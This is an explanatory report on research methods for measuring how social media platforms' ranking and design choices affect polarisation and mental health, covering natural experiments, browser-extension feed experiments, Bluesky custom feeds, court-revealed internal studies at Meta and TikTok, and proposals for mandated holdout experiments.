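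The same caution should apply to experiments that do find harm. Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, discusses a one-week experiment on X in which seeing fewer hostile political posts warmed people's feelings towards the opposing party by 2.11 degrees on a 100-point scale. Becker concedes that such effects are small for any individual, but argues that over millions of users and months or years they add up to a substantial shift towards hostility. They might, but they might also fade after a fortnight or grow as people influence each other, and a one-week test on individuals can't show which.

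### Comparing places before and after a launch

People who hold this view want more evidence about whole communities. One source is a *staggered launch*, in which a product or feature reaches some places before others. Suppose a feature launches in some cities, and residents rate their wellbeing from 0 to 10 before and after:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with the feature | 5.0 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
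| Cities without it | 5.0 | 4.9 | −0.1 |

Wellbeing fell by 0.1 even without the feature, so analysts subtract that fall from the fall in the launch cities, which gives an estimate of −0.4 − (−0.1) = −0.3. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. Its main advantage here is that the estimate includes spillovers between residents, because everyone in a launch city can use the feature.

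The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the launch, both sets of cities would have changed by the same amount. If wellbeing in the launch cities would have fallen by 0.3 anyway, perhaps because a large employer closed, the feature's true effect is only −0.1. Analysts can check whether the two sets moved together in earlier years, but they can't observe how the launch cities would have changed without the launch.

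The assumption is less reliable when the places start at different levels. Suppose the launch cities fall from 6.0 to 5.4 while the others fall from 3.0 to 2.7. The launch cities fell by 0.3 points more, but both sets fell by 10 percent, so in percentage terms the feature appears to have had no effect. We can't tell from the data which comparison is right. This problem doesn't arise when both sets start at the same level, such as 5.0.

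Analysts can also get misleading results from a staggered launch if they compare new adopters with earlier ones. Suppose a feature lowers wellbeing by 0.1 in its first semester at a college and by 0.3 from the second semester on. College A gets it in spring and college B in autumn. Between spring and autumn, wellbeing falls by 0.1 at B and by a further 0.2 at A. Using A as the comparison for B gives −0.1 − (−0.2) = +0.1, which makes a harmful feature look beneficial. Newer methods avoid this by comparing new adopters only with places that don't have the feature yet.

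### Facebook's spread across US colleges

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) applied this approach to Facebook's first years. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread from college to college, and opened to the general public in September 2006. The researchers collected launch dates for 775 colleges, most of them from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the colleges it had recently admitted. They combined the dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey from 2000 to 2008.

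The survey had no question about Facebook use, so the comparison was based on whether a student's college had the site. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges to get it had about 86 users for every 100 undergraduates. The estimate therefore covers both users and the few non-users around them.

After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 SD (95 percent interval roughly 0.02 to 0.15). Braghieri and colleagues equate this to about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job, or to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 percent. The effects seemed to grow with longer exposure. They were stronger among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those living off campus, and the researchers think such comparisons are the likely cause.

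They also calculate that Facebook could account for about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. This figure deserves little weight because it assumes that students' use of Facebook and its effects stayed the same after 2005, and that the effects did not accumulate. The researchers' own results on longer exposure cast doubt on the last assumption.

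The launch order was far from random, since Facebook began with elite universities and reached community colleges much later. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, observes that students at the earliest colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the study's estimated effect. These students may also have been adopting other internet services faster. Removing the earliest group of colleges lowers the estimate to 0.059 SD, with an interval that includes zero, and removing the latest group also makes the result statistically insignificant. The finding therefore relies on comparing places like Harvard and Duke with community colleges, and on assuming that their students' mental health would have changed in parallel without Facebook.

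Braghieri and colleagues found no sign of diverging trends before the launches, and a separate comparison of students at the same college who had been exposed for different lengths of time also pointed to harm. They told Eckles that dropping the earliest colleges could make the estimate too low, since those colleges had the longest exposure and perhaps the most vulnerable students. Eckles replied that higher baseline risk is a reason to worry more about parallel trends. Eckles's argument is stronger, but chance could easily produce the drop from 0.085 to 0.059, so it doesn't show that the original estimate is wrong.

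The number of colleges still waiting for Facebook also shrank quickly, so with the newer methods the researchers could follow the effect for only two survey periods after a launch. Once every college had the site, no comparison group remained, though the slow social changes that worry critics would have continued after that point.

Even a perfect version of this study would miss some effects on society. Difference-in-differences subtracts anything that affects all colleges equally. If Facebook had changed national news or youth culture, students everywhere would have felt it, and the calculation would have removed that effect along with the effects of the economy. The study measures the effect on a college community, which is larger than an individual but much smaller than a country.

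The study also cannot link the harm to a particular design decision, because each college received the whole product at once, including profiles and friend connections. The early site had no content feed, so the result is not direct evidence about the effects of ranking.

The study also provides unexpected support for experiments on individuals. It found that Facebook's arrival increased severe depression by 0.07 SD. The deactivation experiment before the 2018 midterms, which paid individuals to leave Facebook, found an effect of 0.09 SD on a similar question. If spillovers made the effect on a community much larger than the effect on individuals, the first figure should exceed the second. Braghieri and colleagues think the similarity may mean that most of the harm comes from a person's own use, but they warn against relying on it because the two studies covered different people, years and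 versions of Facebook.

Other launches and bans allow similar comparisons. Economists studying the spread of VK, a Russian social network, found that it increased both protests and hate crimes. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) uses Brazil's ban on X in August 2024 to study spillovers directly. It tracks 239,917 users outside Brazil and compares those who followed no Brazilians with those who followed one to three and those who followed at least four. The ban did not apply to any of these users, so if those with more Brazilian contacts became more likely to switch platforms, their contacts would be a plausible reason. This too assumes parallel trends, and people who follow Brazilians may have had other reasons to leave.

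### Sudden changes in a platform's data

When a feature reaches everyone on the same day, no comparison group exists. Analysts can instead look for a jump in the data on that day. In its simplest form, they fit

y = a + b × t + J × after + d × t × after

where t counts days from the launch and "after" is 0 before it and 1 from then on. This draws one line through the earlier data and another through the later data. J is the gap between them on launch day, and analysts read it as the immediate effect. They have to assume that the old trend would have continued smoothly and that nothing else changed that day.

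Malik and Pfeffer (2016), in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, used a more flexible version that fits curves. They studied friendships in Facebook's New Orleans network around 26 March 2008, when Facebook introduced "People You May Know", a list of suggested friends. Before then, users had formed about 314 new friendships a day. The estimated increase ranged from 201 to 356 a day, or 64 to 113 percent, depending on the curve.

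Each new friendship also completed about 64 percent more triangles (groups of three people who are all friends with each other), as one would expect from a feature that suggests friends of friends.

The same paper includes a case with no public record of the company's decision. In March 2004, the average film rating on Netflix jumped by about 0.12 stars, from around 3.44. An earlier researcher had guessed that Netflix had changed the words attached to each star, for example from "superb movie" to "loved it". Malik and Pfeffer found no announcement, and Netflix didn't answer their enquiry. They could measure the jump quite precisely, but they couldn't tell which decision, if any, had caused it.

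The researchers also couldn't identify the exact day of the change, perhaps because Netflix released it gradually, as companies often do to reduce risk. A gradual release makes the jump in the data harder to locate. Their methods also did not fully account for the similarity between one day's figures and the next day's, an omission that tends to make results look more certain than they are.

Sudden-change designs work well for clicks, ratings and friendships, which can respond within a day, but much less well for polarisation or trust in institutions. If a new ranking rule made a country more hostile over five years, the data would show no jump on launch day, and the company would have made many other changes by the time the hostility was visible.

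### Using models to connect individuals and populations

Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose using models of how things spread to connect user-level tests with population trends. A modeller takes the effect on one person from an experiment, adds assumptions about who influences whom, and calculates the expected effect across the platform. If the prediction matches what later happens, the explanation gains support from both kinds of evidence.

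If each share of a false story leads to an average of 1.2 further shares, one post produces about 32 shares in total over ten rounds. Suppose an experiment finds that a warning label makes people 25 percent less likely to share. Labeling the story from the beginning lowers the average to 0.9 further shares and the total to about 7, a reduction of 79 percent. If the label appears only after the eighth round, the total is about 28, a reduction of 12 percent. The same effect on individuals can therefore produce very different effects on the population, depending on when the label appears.

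Something like this seems to have happened with Community Notes, the crowd-written fact-checks on X. Experiments had found that the notes reduce sharing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a model, fitted to data from the 2020 US election, which predicted that the notes would barely change how much misinformation people saw. In the model, popular accounts can spread a post widely before a note appears, and many posts never get one. A separate study of actual posts then found that the notes came too late to reduce engagement with misinformation much. The experiments on individuals had made the notes look more effective than they were, whereas critics usually expect such experiments to understate effects.

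These models extrapolate from an effect measured on a few people to a platform where everyone has the change, usually assuming that people's habits and connections stay fixed as the change spreads. Two models can fit the same past data and still predict different effects for a new policy. Checking a prediction against later events, as happened with Community Notes, is a much better test than a close fit to old data.

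Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the wider strategy *triangulation*. Each method can fail in its own way, so agreement between different methods is more convincing than another study of the same kind. Felton cites the link between cigarettes and lung cancer as a case where combining imperfect evidence worked, and warns that piling up studies with a shared flaw achieves little. Neither paper gives a rule for how much agreement is enough or what to conclude when the methods disagree.

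The evidence on mental health already agrees to some extent, since people who leave Facebook feel slightly better and students felt worse after it arrived. Polarisation is harder, partly because modellers have less data. A platform can log every share of a false story, but it has no comparable record of one person's hostility making another more hostile, so modellers largely have to assume how strong that influence is.

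## The view that outside researchers can run the experiments themselves

When a platform runs an experiment, it decides which alternatives to test. Meta made that choice in 2020, so nobody learned how voters would have reacted to a feed built to reduce hostility. Supporters of independent experiments want outside researchers to build such feeds. In their practical guide, Piccardi and colleagues argue that outsiders can try changes that a company would never test because they conflict with its business.

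Partnerships with platforms are also scarce. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, argue that a handful of companies choosing partners case by case could never meet the needs of researchers and policymakers around the world. Companies rarely disclose their internal experiments, so nobody else can repeat them. An independent team can publish its code for others to check and reuse.

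### How a browser extension changes a feed

Most of these experiments use a *browser extension*, a small program, such as an ad blocker, that can alter web pages in a person's browser. Participants keep their own accounts and friends. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one on X in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

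When a participant opens X, the page requests posts from X's server. X ranks them as usual and sends back an ordered batch. The extension has modified the browser function that handles this reply, so it intercepts the batch before the page displays it and forwards the posts to the researchers' server.

Software first picks out the political posts. A large language model then checks each one for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party's supporters, support for political violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post scores one point for each attitude, and the researchers counted a score of four or more as hostile. A post that only insults the other party's voters would score 1 and stay where it is. If it also called for violence, rejected any compromise and warned against befriending those voters, it would score 4.

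The server then reorders the batch and returns it to the extension, which passes it to the page. The page displays the posts as though X had sent them in that order. This adds about three seconds when the feed first opens. The control group has the same delay, so the delay cannot explain a difference between the groups.

Moving posts down is easier than moving them up, because the extension receives only the posts that X has already selected. To show people more hostile posts, the researchers had to take them from other participants' feeds.

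### Hostile posts on X

The study had two experiments, each with its own control group. 1,256 people completed it, 727 in the experiment that demoted hostile posts and 529 in the one that added them. It lasted ten days, but the feeds were altered for only the last seven, after a three-day baseline period. During the baseline, about a tenth of the posts in people's feeds were hostile. Demoting hostile posts cut exposure to them by 91 percent relative to the control group, and adding them raised it by 23 percent.

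Afterwards, participants rated the opposing party's supporters on a *feeling thermometer* from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts rated them 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (95 percent interval 0.15 to 4.06), the figure Becker cited. People who had seen more rated them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects to three or more years of the rise in hostility between American parties. *Science* published the study in 2025.

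Both results only just pass the usual significance threshold. The first experiment had a standard error of about one degree, so by the 2.8 rule it could reliably detect only effects of about 2.8 degrees or more. When an experiment this size finds a significant result for a smaller effect, the estimate tends to be too large, because a sample that underestimated the effect would not have reached significance. The true effects may therefore be smaller than two degrees, but they are unlikely to be zero. If hostile posts made no difference, two separate experiments would both give results this strong in the predicted directions only about once in 3,000 attempts.

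People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, while those who saw more reported more. These differences were no longer significant by the final survey. Neither experiment significantly changed reposts, likes or time spent on X, but with a few hundred people in each group, both could have missed changes that a company would care about.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

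A week is too short to show whether warmer feelings last. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer experiment, from September 2024 to February 2025, on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. They invited researchers to submit *rankers*, programs that choose or order posts, and picked three entries with help from a panel of academic judges. They added two rankers of their own, which used software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw partly funded the tests of these two, so the experiment was independent of the three platforms but not of the technology industry.

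| Ranker | What it changed | Fall in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | 0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
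| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied leanings | 0.044 SD |

Software randomly assigned each participant one of these rankers or the platforms' normal ranking. The main analysis, planned in advance, compared all five rankers combined with the control group. Affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between participants' ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because participants felt cooler towards their own side.

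Stray and colleagues compare this effect with a national trend of 0.6 degrees a year, which makes it equal to about two and a half years of change. Measured against the trend of 0.021 SD a year that Allcott and colleagues cited, it equals little more than one year. Either way, the effect is about as large as the non-significant estimate for five weeks away from Facebook in 2020, so the new experiment doesn't contradict the 2020 results as sharply as comparing "significant" with "not significant" would suggest.

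The evidence for the fall is moderate. The result was significant only at the 5 percent level, and with ten planned main outcomes, at least one false positive was fairly likely. The estimates for all five rankers pointed in the same direction, which is encouraging, but less so than agreement among five separate experiments, because the rankers share a control group. If that group had become more hostile by chance, all five rankers would have looked beneficial.

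The rankers reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes, or about 19 seconds, on X. Diverse Approval was an exception and reduced active time there. Stray and colleagues infer that a ranking that is better for society need not be worse for business. The results for X support this, at least for desktop use, but a company would also want to know the effects on advertising revenue and phone use.

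Participants also reported slightly worse experiences. An index of questions, such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly, fell by 0.038 SD. Most of the drop came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because these replaced posts people valued with posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow. Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarisation and also one of the largest reductions in reported experience.

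The experiment found no significant effect on wellbeing, empathy with the other party's supporters, support for political violence, or beliefs about the other side's support for violence. It also found no effect on knowledge of the news, even among people whose ranker added news to their feeds.

#### Who stayed, and what they received

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis. The final survey in January 2025 was answered by 3,739 people, 22 percent of those who had installed it. The researchers had hoped for up to 12,000.

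The people who left in the first week could not have been reacting to a new ranker, because everyone kept the platforms' normal ranking for at least the first two weeks. Their departure makes the sample less typical of social media users without making the treatment and control groups differ. Later departures could have unbalanced the groups, but Stray and colleagues found no sign that they did.

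The smaller sample did reduce precision. With 3,739 final answers split five to two between treatment and control, a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.1 SD or larger, nearly four times the effect the researchers found. Nyhan and colleagues made the estimates more precise by using each person's earlier answers.

The participants were also unusual. They were willing to let researchers' software read their feeds, 62 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and they did at least 30 percent of their social media browsing on a desktop computer. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, so someone at the 30 percent minimum would have seen the platforms' normal ranking for the other 70 percent of their browsing. This probably weakened the effects.

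By the January survey, participants had used the rankers for roughly three to four months rather than six, because some rankers started in early September and others in October. Stray and colleagues think this was long enough for the effects to settle, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm in about three months. That seems reasonable for habits such as time spent, but hostility towards a political party might change more slowly.

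Even in this experiment, it is hard to trace an effect to one design decision. The most precise estimate is an average over five rankers, so it doesn't measure the effect of any single design that a platform would launch. The rankers also changed during the study. The team behind Diverse Approval raised the minimum share of political and social posts from 15 to 20 percent on 12 October and lowered it again nine days later. They then widened the range of news sources, shortened the permitted age of posts, and began filtering out local politics. For about the first two weeks, a bug kept the ranker from working on twitter.com, though it worked on x.com. The researchers kept a dated log of the changes and the bug, so readers can at least see how Diverse Approval worked on a given day.

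A ranker's name can also misdescribe what it does. Stray and colleagues dropped a component meant to recognise nuance after finding that it mostly favoured long comments. They did not systematically validate the language model that judged whether posts would appeal to both parties.

### A toxicity filter that worsened mental health

Independent researchers can also test changes that most people would assume are beneficial. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used an extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Jigsaw's software predicted the share of people who would call each item toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid items for which that share was above 0.33. For half of the treatment group, it also hid posts that treated opponents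 as inferior or less than human.

The control group also had two halves. One half saw everything, and the extension hid a similar amount of content at random from the other half, to test whether missing posts upset people whatever the posts contained. The random hiding had no effect on mental health, so gaps in the feed are unlikely to explain what happened in the treatment group.

The filter cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75 percent to almost nothing. Their symptoms of anxiety and depression then rose by 0.15 SD relative to the control group, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.25. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either condition on standard screening questionnaires rose by 12.1 percentage points. Before the study, 31 percent had such symptoms. Symptoms were still higher in a follow-up survey at twelve weeks.

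Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter removed social contact along with the rudeness. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, though this result comes from fewer people because the researchers added the question partway through the study. The harm was greater among people whose feeds had more posts from peers and close to zero among people who mainly used Reddit, where users follow topics more than friends.

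The finding is surprising enough to need replication. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, only 664 entered the main analysis, although the two groups lost people at similar rates. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no effect on wellbeing with a much larger sample. However, it used different questions and combined five rankers, none of which simply hid toxic posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt less angry and sad while browsing a feed with fewer hostile political posts. These results are compatible, since someone could feel calmer while scrolling and lonelier after six weeks, but no experiment has yet shown both effects in the same people.

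The study also doesn't show what would happen if a platform hid toxic posts from everyone. If people felt lonely because a conversation continued without them, a filter for all users might not have the same effect, since it would end the conversation. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues stress that their findings do not make moderation futile, and cite evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crimes. They suggest that platforms could put a warning over toxic posts and let users decide whether to look.

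### Running a feed on an open platform

A browser extension alters a feed after the platform has built it. On Bluesky, a social network similar to X with about 40 million users in October 2025, researchers can build the feed themselves. Bluesky lets anyone run a *custom feed*, which users can add to the app beside the company's own. When a user opens one, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed operator's server, which returns an ordered list of posts for Bluesky to display. The list can include any public post on the network, so researchers are not limited to posts the company has already selected. Custom feeds also appear in the ordinary app, so they are not restricted to desktop browsers.

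*Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes a feed of this kind that has run since March 2025. It shows people posts about academic papers from accounts they follow, newest first, and has more than 1,000 users a day. The researchers did not pay or advertise to recruit them. Because each request identifies the user, the server can randomly assign users different rankings, and by November 2025 it was showing some users a version that included reposts.

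The server also saves the top 30 posts that each alternative ranking would have offered a user at a given moment. Outsiders studying Facebook or X never get this record. The record shows exactly how two rankings would have differed, but not how the user would have reacted to the one they didn't see.

Greenwood and Garg's published results are observational, and they illustrate why randomised tests are useful. Users liked about 0.5 more posts about research in the week after they first opened the feed than in the week before. The feed may have caused the increase, or users may have tried it because they had become more interested in reading papers. Users were also four times as likely to like the first post in the feed as the fifth. The post's position may have caused this difference, or some users may have opened the feed just after a friend posted, in order to like that post. Randomising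 the order of posts would help distinguish these two explanations.

Researchers can change other parts of Bluesky as well. A *labeler* is a service that attaches labels to posts, and a *client* is the app people use to read them. To test warnings on false posts, Condom-Tibau and colleagues suggest combining a labeler that finds such posts with a modified client that shows the labels to a random half of participants. They also propose that the client only simulate reposts of false stories, so that the experiment doesn't spread them. Participants would then miss the replies that a real repost might have attracted, which could change how they behave.

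These experiments still depend on volunteers and take considerable engineering. Greenwood and Garg built a prototype in under two days, but a version that could quickly serve many people took several months. About half of the users who got past the consent notices rarely returned after the first week. Bluesky's users also differ from Facebook's, and people who choose a feed of academic papers differ even more. An experiment on Bluesky can test a general idea about ranking, but the size of the effect may not carry over to another platform.

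Openness makes it easier to inspect feeds that other people run. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) examined 64,853 sets of posts with identical text across 250 Bluesky feeds. In a third of the sets, a feed returned one copy and omitted another. Authors whom a feed had not shown before tended to rank lower, even with the same words at the same time.

### An alternative ranker is not a past decision

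All of these experiments measure what happens when researchers replace a company's current ranking with their own, but tracing an effect to a company's decision requires comparing its current ranking with the one it would otherwise have used. For this subject, that limit matters more than attrition or sample size.

Suppose average hostility is 60 on some scale under a platform's current ranking and 58 under a ranker that researchers built. The experiment correctly finds that the researchers' ranker lowers hostility by 2 points, but it can't show whether the company raised or lowered hostility when it replaced its previous ranking. Hostility under the previous ranking might have been 55, in which case the company's change made people more hostile, or 65, in which case the change helped.

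Researchers could try to rebuild the old ranking inside an extension, but they would lack most of what they need. For example, X decided in July 2026 to boost posts by mutuals. An extension could move those posts down within the batch that X delivers, but the posts that the boost had pushed out of the batch would still be missing. The researchers would also need the predictions X's model made for every candidate post. Even the current ranking could change during the experiment, since X can adjust its weights without telling anyone.

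Outsiders can observe a company's real ranking without altering it. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded Reddit's r/popular feed every two minutes for about 11 months and estimated which posts rose and how their position affected comments. But they couldn't randomly assign a different ranking, so they had to compare posts that merely looked similar.

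Outsiders can test a company's own decision directly if the company leaves the alternative available as a setting. X offers both a ranked and a chronological feed, and researchers used that choice for an experiment in 2023. Companies rarely leave such a setting, however. Users of X can't, for example, choose to have their feed ranked with the weight that replies had last year.

Where no setting exists, an independent experiment can still supply one step in the argument. Suppose a company's internal test showed that a past change had raised people's exposure to hostile posts by 23 percent. The second experiment by Piccardi and colleagues would suggest that a week of this exposure made users about 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party, provided that the extra posts were similar to those in the experiment and had the same effect when the company's ranking put them in users' feeds. The researchers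 can estimate the 2.5 degrees without the company's help, but they would need the company to provide the 23 percent.

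## The view that platforms should be made to run and publish long experiments

Only a platform can randomly assign its design changes to users, for example by keeping some users on last year's version and comparing them with everybody else. Large platforms run thousands of tests a year but publish very few, and outsiders can't tell what the platforms leave out. Supporters of this view want the law to require companies to run certain long experiments and publish the results, even when those are embarrassing.

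A company can mislead people by choosing what to publish, even if every number it publishes is true. In December 2021, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, reported that more than 90 percent of teenagers who set the app's new "Take a Break" reminder kept it on. George Volichenko, a data scientist who joined Instagram's wellbeing team the following April, told a jury in Oakland in August 2026 that he had measured how many teenagers used such features at all and found that about two in every thousand did, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* (2026). Managers had considered switching the reminder on by default, but refused because they expected it to hurt the app's core metrics. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta settled with 52 attorneys general the week Volichenko testified, admitting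 no wrongdoing.

Partnerships with academics solve part of the problem. Meta could not suppress the findings of the 2020 election project, for example. But a company still decides which partnerships to enter, and the experiments can be narrow. The University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) criticises a recent experiment that removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, for three months. Meta had already filtered the feed before the experiment began, so the study measured the effect of a little more filtering and couldn't show what would have happened with much less.

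### Results that came out in court

In late 2019, Meta's researchers designed an experiment with the survey company Nielsen, under the code name Project Mercury. They planned to ask a random group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while a comparison group carried on as usual. They would use surveys, the apps' logs and smartphone data to measure the effects on polarisation, news consumption, wellbeing and everyday social contact. They considered the design much better than the existing published work.

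Most of what the public knows about the project comes from *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by lawyers for US school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project, on the grounds that negative press coverage of the company had biased participants' answers.

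Some people inside Meta doubted this explanation. Nick Clegg asked whether the company could really attribute the whole effect to media coverage. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that if Meta kept bad results quiet and they leaked, the company would look like the tobacco firms that hid what they knew about cigarettes. In Reuters' first story, Horwitz reported that staff assured Clegg the conclusions were valid, but the later text in Carrier Management (2025) mentions only one staffer who insisted on this.

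LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) reports a fuller defence from Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone. He said the pilot was meant to test whether the study design could overcome *expectation effects*: people who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better when they quit, whatever its actual effect on them. According to Stone, the pilot did not overcome this problem, so Meta stopped. He added that other researchers had already published deactivation studies showing the same thing.

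The defence has some merit. Participants know whether they have left Facebook, so a deactivation experiment has no placebo, and answers about mood are easy to influence. But the same flaw affected the deactivation experiment in the 2020 election project, which Meta was helping to run that autumn. Allcott and colleagues published those results, reported a 0.060 SD improvement in mood, and discussed the limits. So within about a year, Meta worked on two experiments with much the same question and the same weakness, and the public got the results only of the one that outside academics had the right to publish.

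As the lawyers describe it, the pilot is weak evidence of harm. They don't give the number of participants or the size of the effect, and Meta was opposing the release of the underlying documents when they filed the brief. By the earlier formula, detecting an effect of 0.06 SD takes about 4,400 people in each group, which is a lot for a pilot. Publishing the pilot would have shown whether it was unusually large, the effect was unusually large, or some of the reported differences were due to chance.

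The same brief contains another example of selective publication. In 2018, Meta surveyed 20,000 US Facebook users and classed 3.1 percent as having severe "problematic use", meaning roughly that they had lost control of their use and it was damaging their lives. Another 55 percent had a mild form. Meta published the 3.1 percent as an upper bound. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries, with revised questions, gave 12.5 percent, and the lawyers say Meta never released it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but readers of the first couldn't have known that different questions could give a figure four times as high.

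TikTok tested a prompt that, by default, appeared after a teenager had spent 60 minutes on the app in a day, and found that average use fell 1.4 percent, from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. The public learned of this by accident when Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in October 2024 and failed to redact the complaint properly. Reporters could read the hidden passages before a judge sealed the complaint, as LegalReader describes.

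The complaint also alleges that TikTok had three measures of success for the prompt. The first was "improving public trust" through media coverage, and none was less screen time. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the lawsuit alleges that the company planned to revisit the design if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10 percent, or about 11 minutes a day. TikTok replied that the complaint took outdated documents out of context and picked misleading quotations, and it criticised news organisations for publishing sealed material.

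TikTok's result is more useful than Meta's for tracing effects because it concerns one feature and includes the size of the effect. But its reliability depends on what the 108.5-minute figure measures. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) describes it as the time teenagers spent on the app "beforehand". If that is right, the estimate comes from a before-and-after comparison, and a school holiday could easily have hidden a larger effect or produced a small one. If 108.5 minutes was the average in a randomised control group, the estimate is much more trustworthy.

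### The Knight-Georgetown proposal

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by a group of researchers and industry experts, contains the most detailed plan for compulsory experiments. It proposes that platforms should always have a holdout running, in which a random group of users goes without design changes for at least 12 months. Platforms would have to publish the aggregate, anonymised results, and an independent third party would audit the experiment. Platforms would also have to measure and publish the total harm that their ranking does to at-risk groups. This last requirement appears in the versions for European and global policymakers but not in the version for the United States.

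The experiments have to be long because short tests can mismeasure what users want. If a platform sends fewer annoying notifications, people may open the app less at first, and a product team may drop the idea after two weeks. Over several months, the same change might leave users more satisfied and less likely to quit. Yet most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than a business quarter, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*.

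The Knight-Georgetown Institute also expects publication to change what companies build. If the results showed that a year of product changes had left users less satisfied than people who didn't get the changes, managers would have to explain why. The institute argues that companies would design for users' interests to avoid this. That seems optimistic. A newspaper might report a large drop in satisfaction, but a drop of 0.02 SD could matter across a billion users without embarrassing the company.

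A more basic limit is that a year-long holdout measures all of the year's changes together, so it can't show which decision caused an effect. Suppose a platform launches 500 changes and people in the holdout end the year 0.03 standard deviations happier than everyone else. Most of the changes may have done a little harm, or one may have done all of it. The platform could run a separate holdout for each important change, but the institute acknowledges that only a limited number of meaningful holdouts can run at once. Small companies can run even fewer, because a holdout of 100,000 people is a tiny fraction of Facebook's users but a tenth of the users of a service with a million.

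### Publishing the results of ordinary tests

Platforms already test many changes one at a time, so another approach is to make them publish those tests. A Minnesota law that grew out of a 2024 bill requires this. The state attorney general's office had sought advice from Ravi Iyer, a former Meta research manager who now helps run the Neely Center at the University of Southern California. The center's design code for social media also calls on platforms to publish the results of product experiments. Rausch and Iyer write that the law left out some of what Iyer had wanted but was still a significant victory.

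The law, as printed in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025), requires a platform to describe every product experiment it has conducted on 1,000 or more users, including what each group received. The platform must also give results, but only for how much people viewed or engaged with content that users call high or low quality, content that fits or goes against users' stated preferences, and content that breaks the platform's rules.

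These outcomes don't cover most of what people argue about. TikTok would have had to describe its test of the time-limit prompt, but apparently not to reveal that use fell by only a minute and a half. Project Mercury's scores for depression and loneliness could also have stayed private, even if more than 1,000 people had taken part. A Knight-Georgetown holdout wouldn't have reproduced Project Mercury's experiment, because it keeps people on an older version of the product rather than asking them to leave. Of the proposals so far, only the duty to measure harm to at-risk groups would have pushed Meta towards publishing something similar, and that duty doesn't require a randomised experiment.

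Minnesota legislators introduced another bill in 2026, according to track.mn's *HF3980*. It would make platforms disclose the inputs to their ranking systems, group the weights into four levels of importance, and publish each year the metrics they use to judge the teams that design the systems. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says the bill also calls for long-term impact assessments modelled on the institute's guidelines. If a rule like this had applied to TikTok in 2024, the public might have learned about the "public trust" measure without a lawsuit. But four levels are too coarse to reveal most changes to a ranking. For example, X's penalty for posts marked "not interested" grew by more than a quarter in 2026 and could easily have stayed at the same level.

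### What regulators can already demand

Articles 34 and 35 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks to society that their services create, including through ranking. Article 35 mentions testing and adapting ranking systems as one way to comply. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes that regulators apply the law by treating long holdouts as a leading tool for risk assessment, and by having the auditors who check compliance under Article 37 examine how companies build them. But a company can assess its risks without running a randomized experiment, and the DSA gives the European Commission no explicit power to order a particular experiment.

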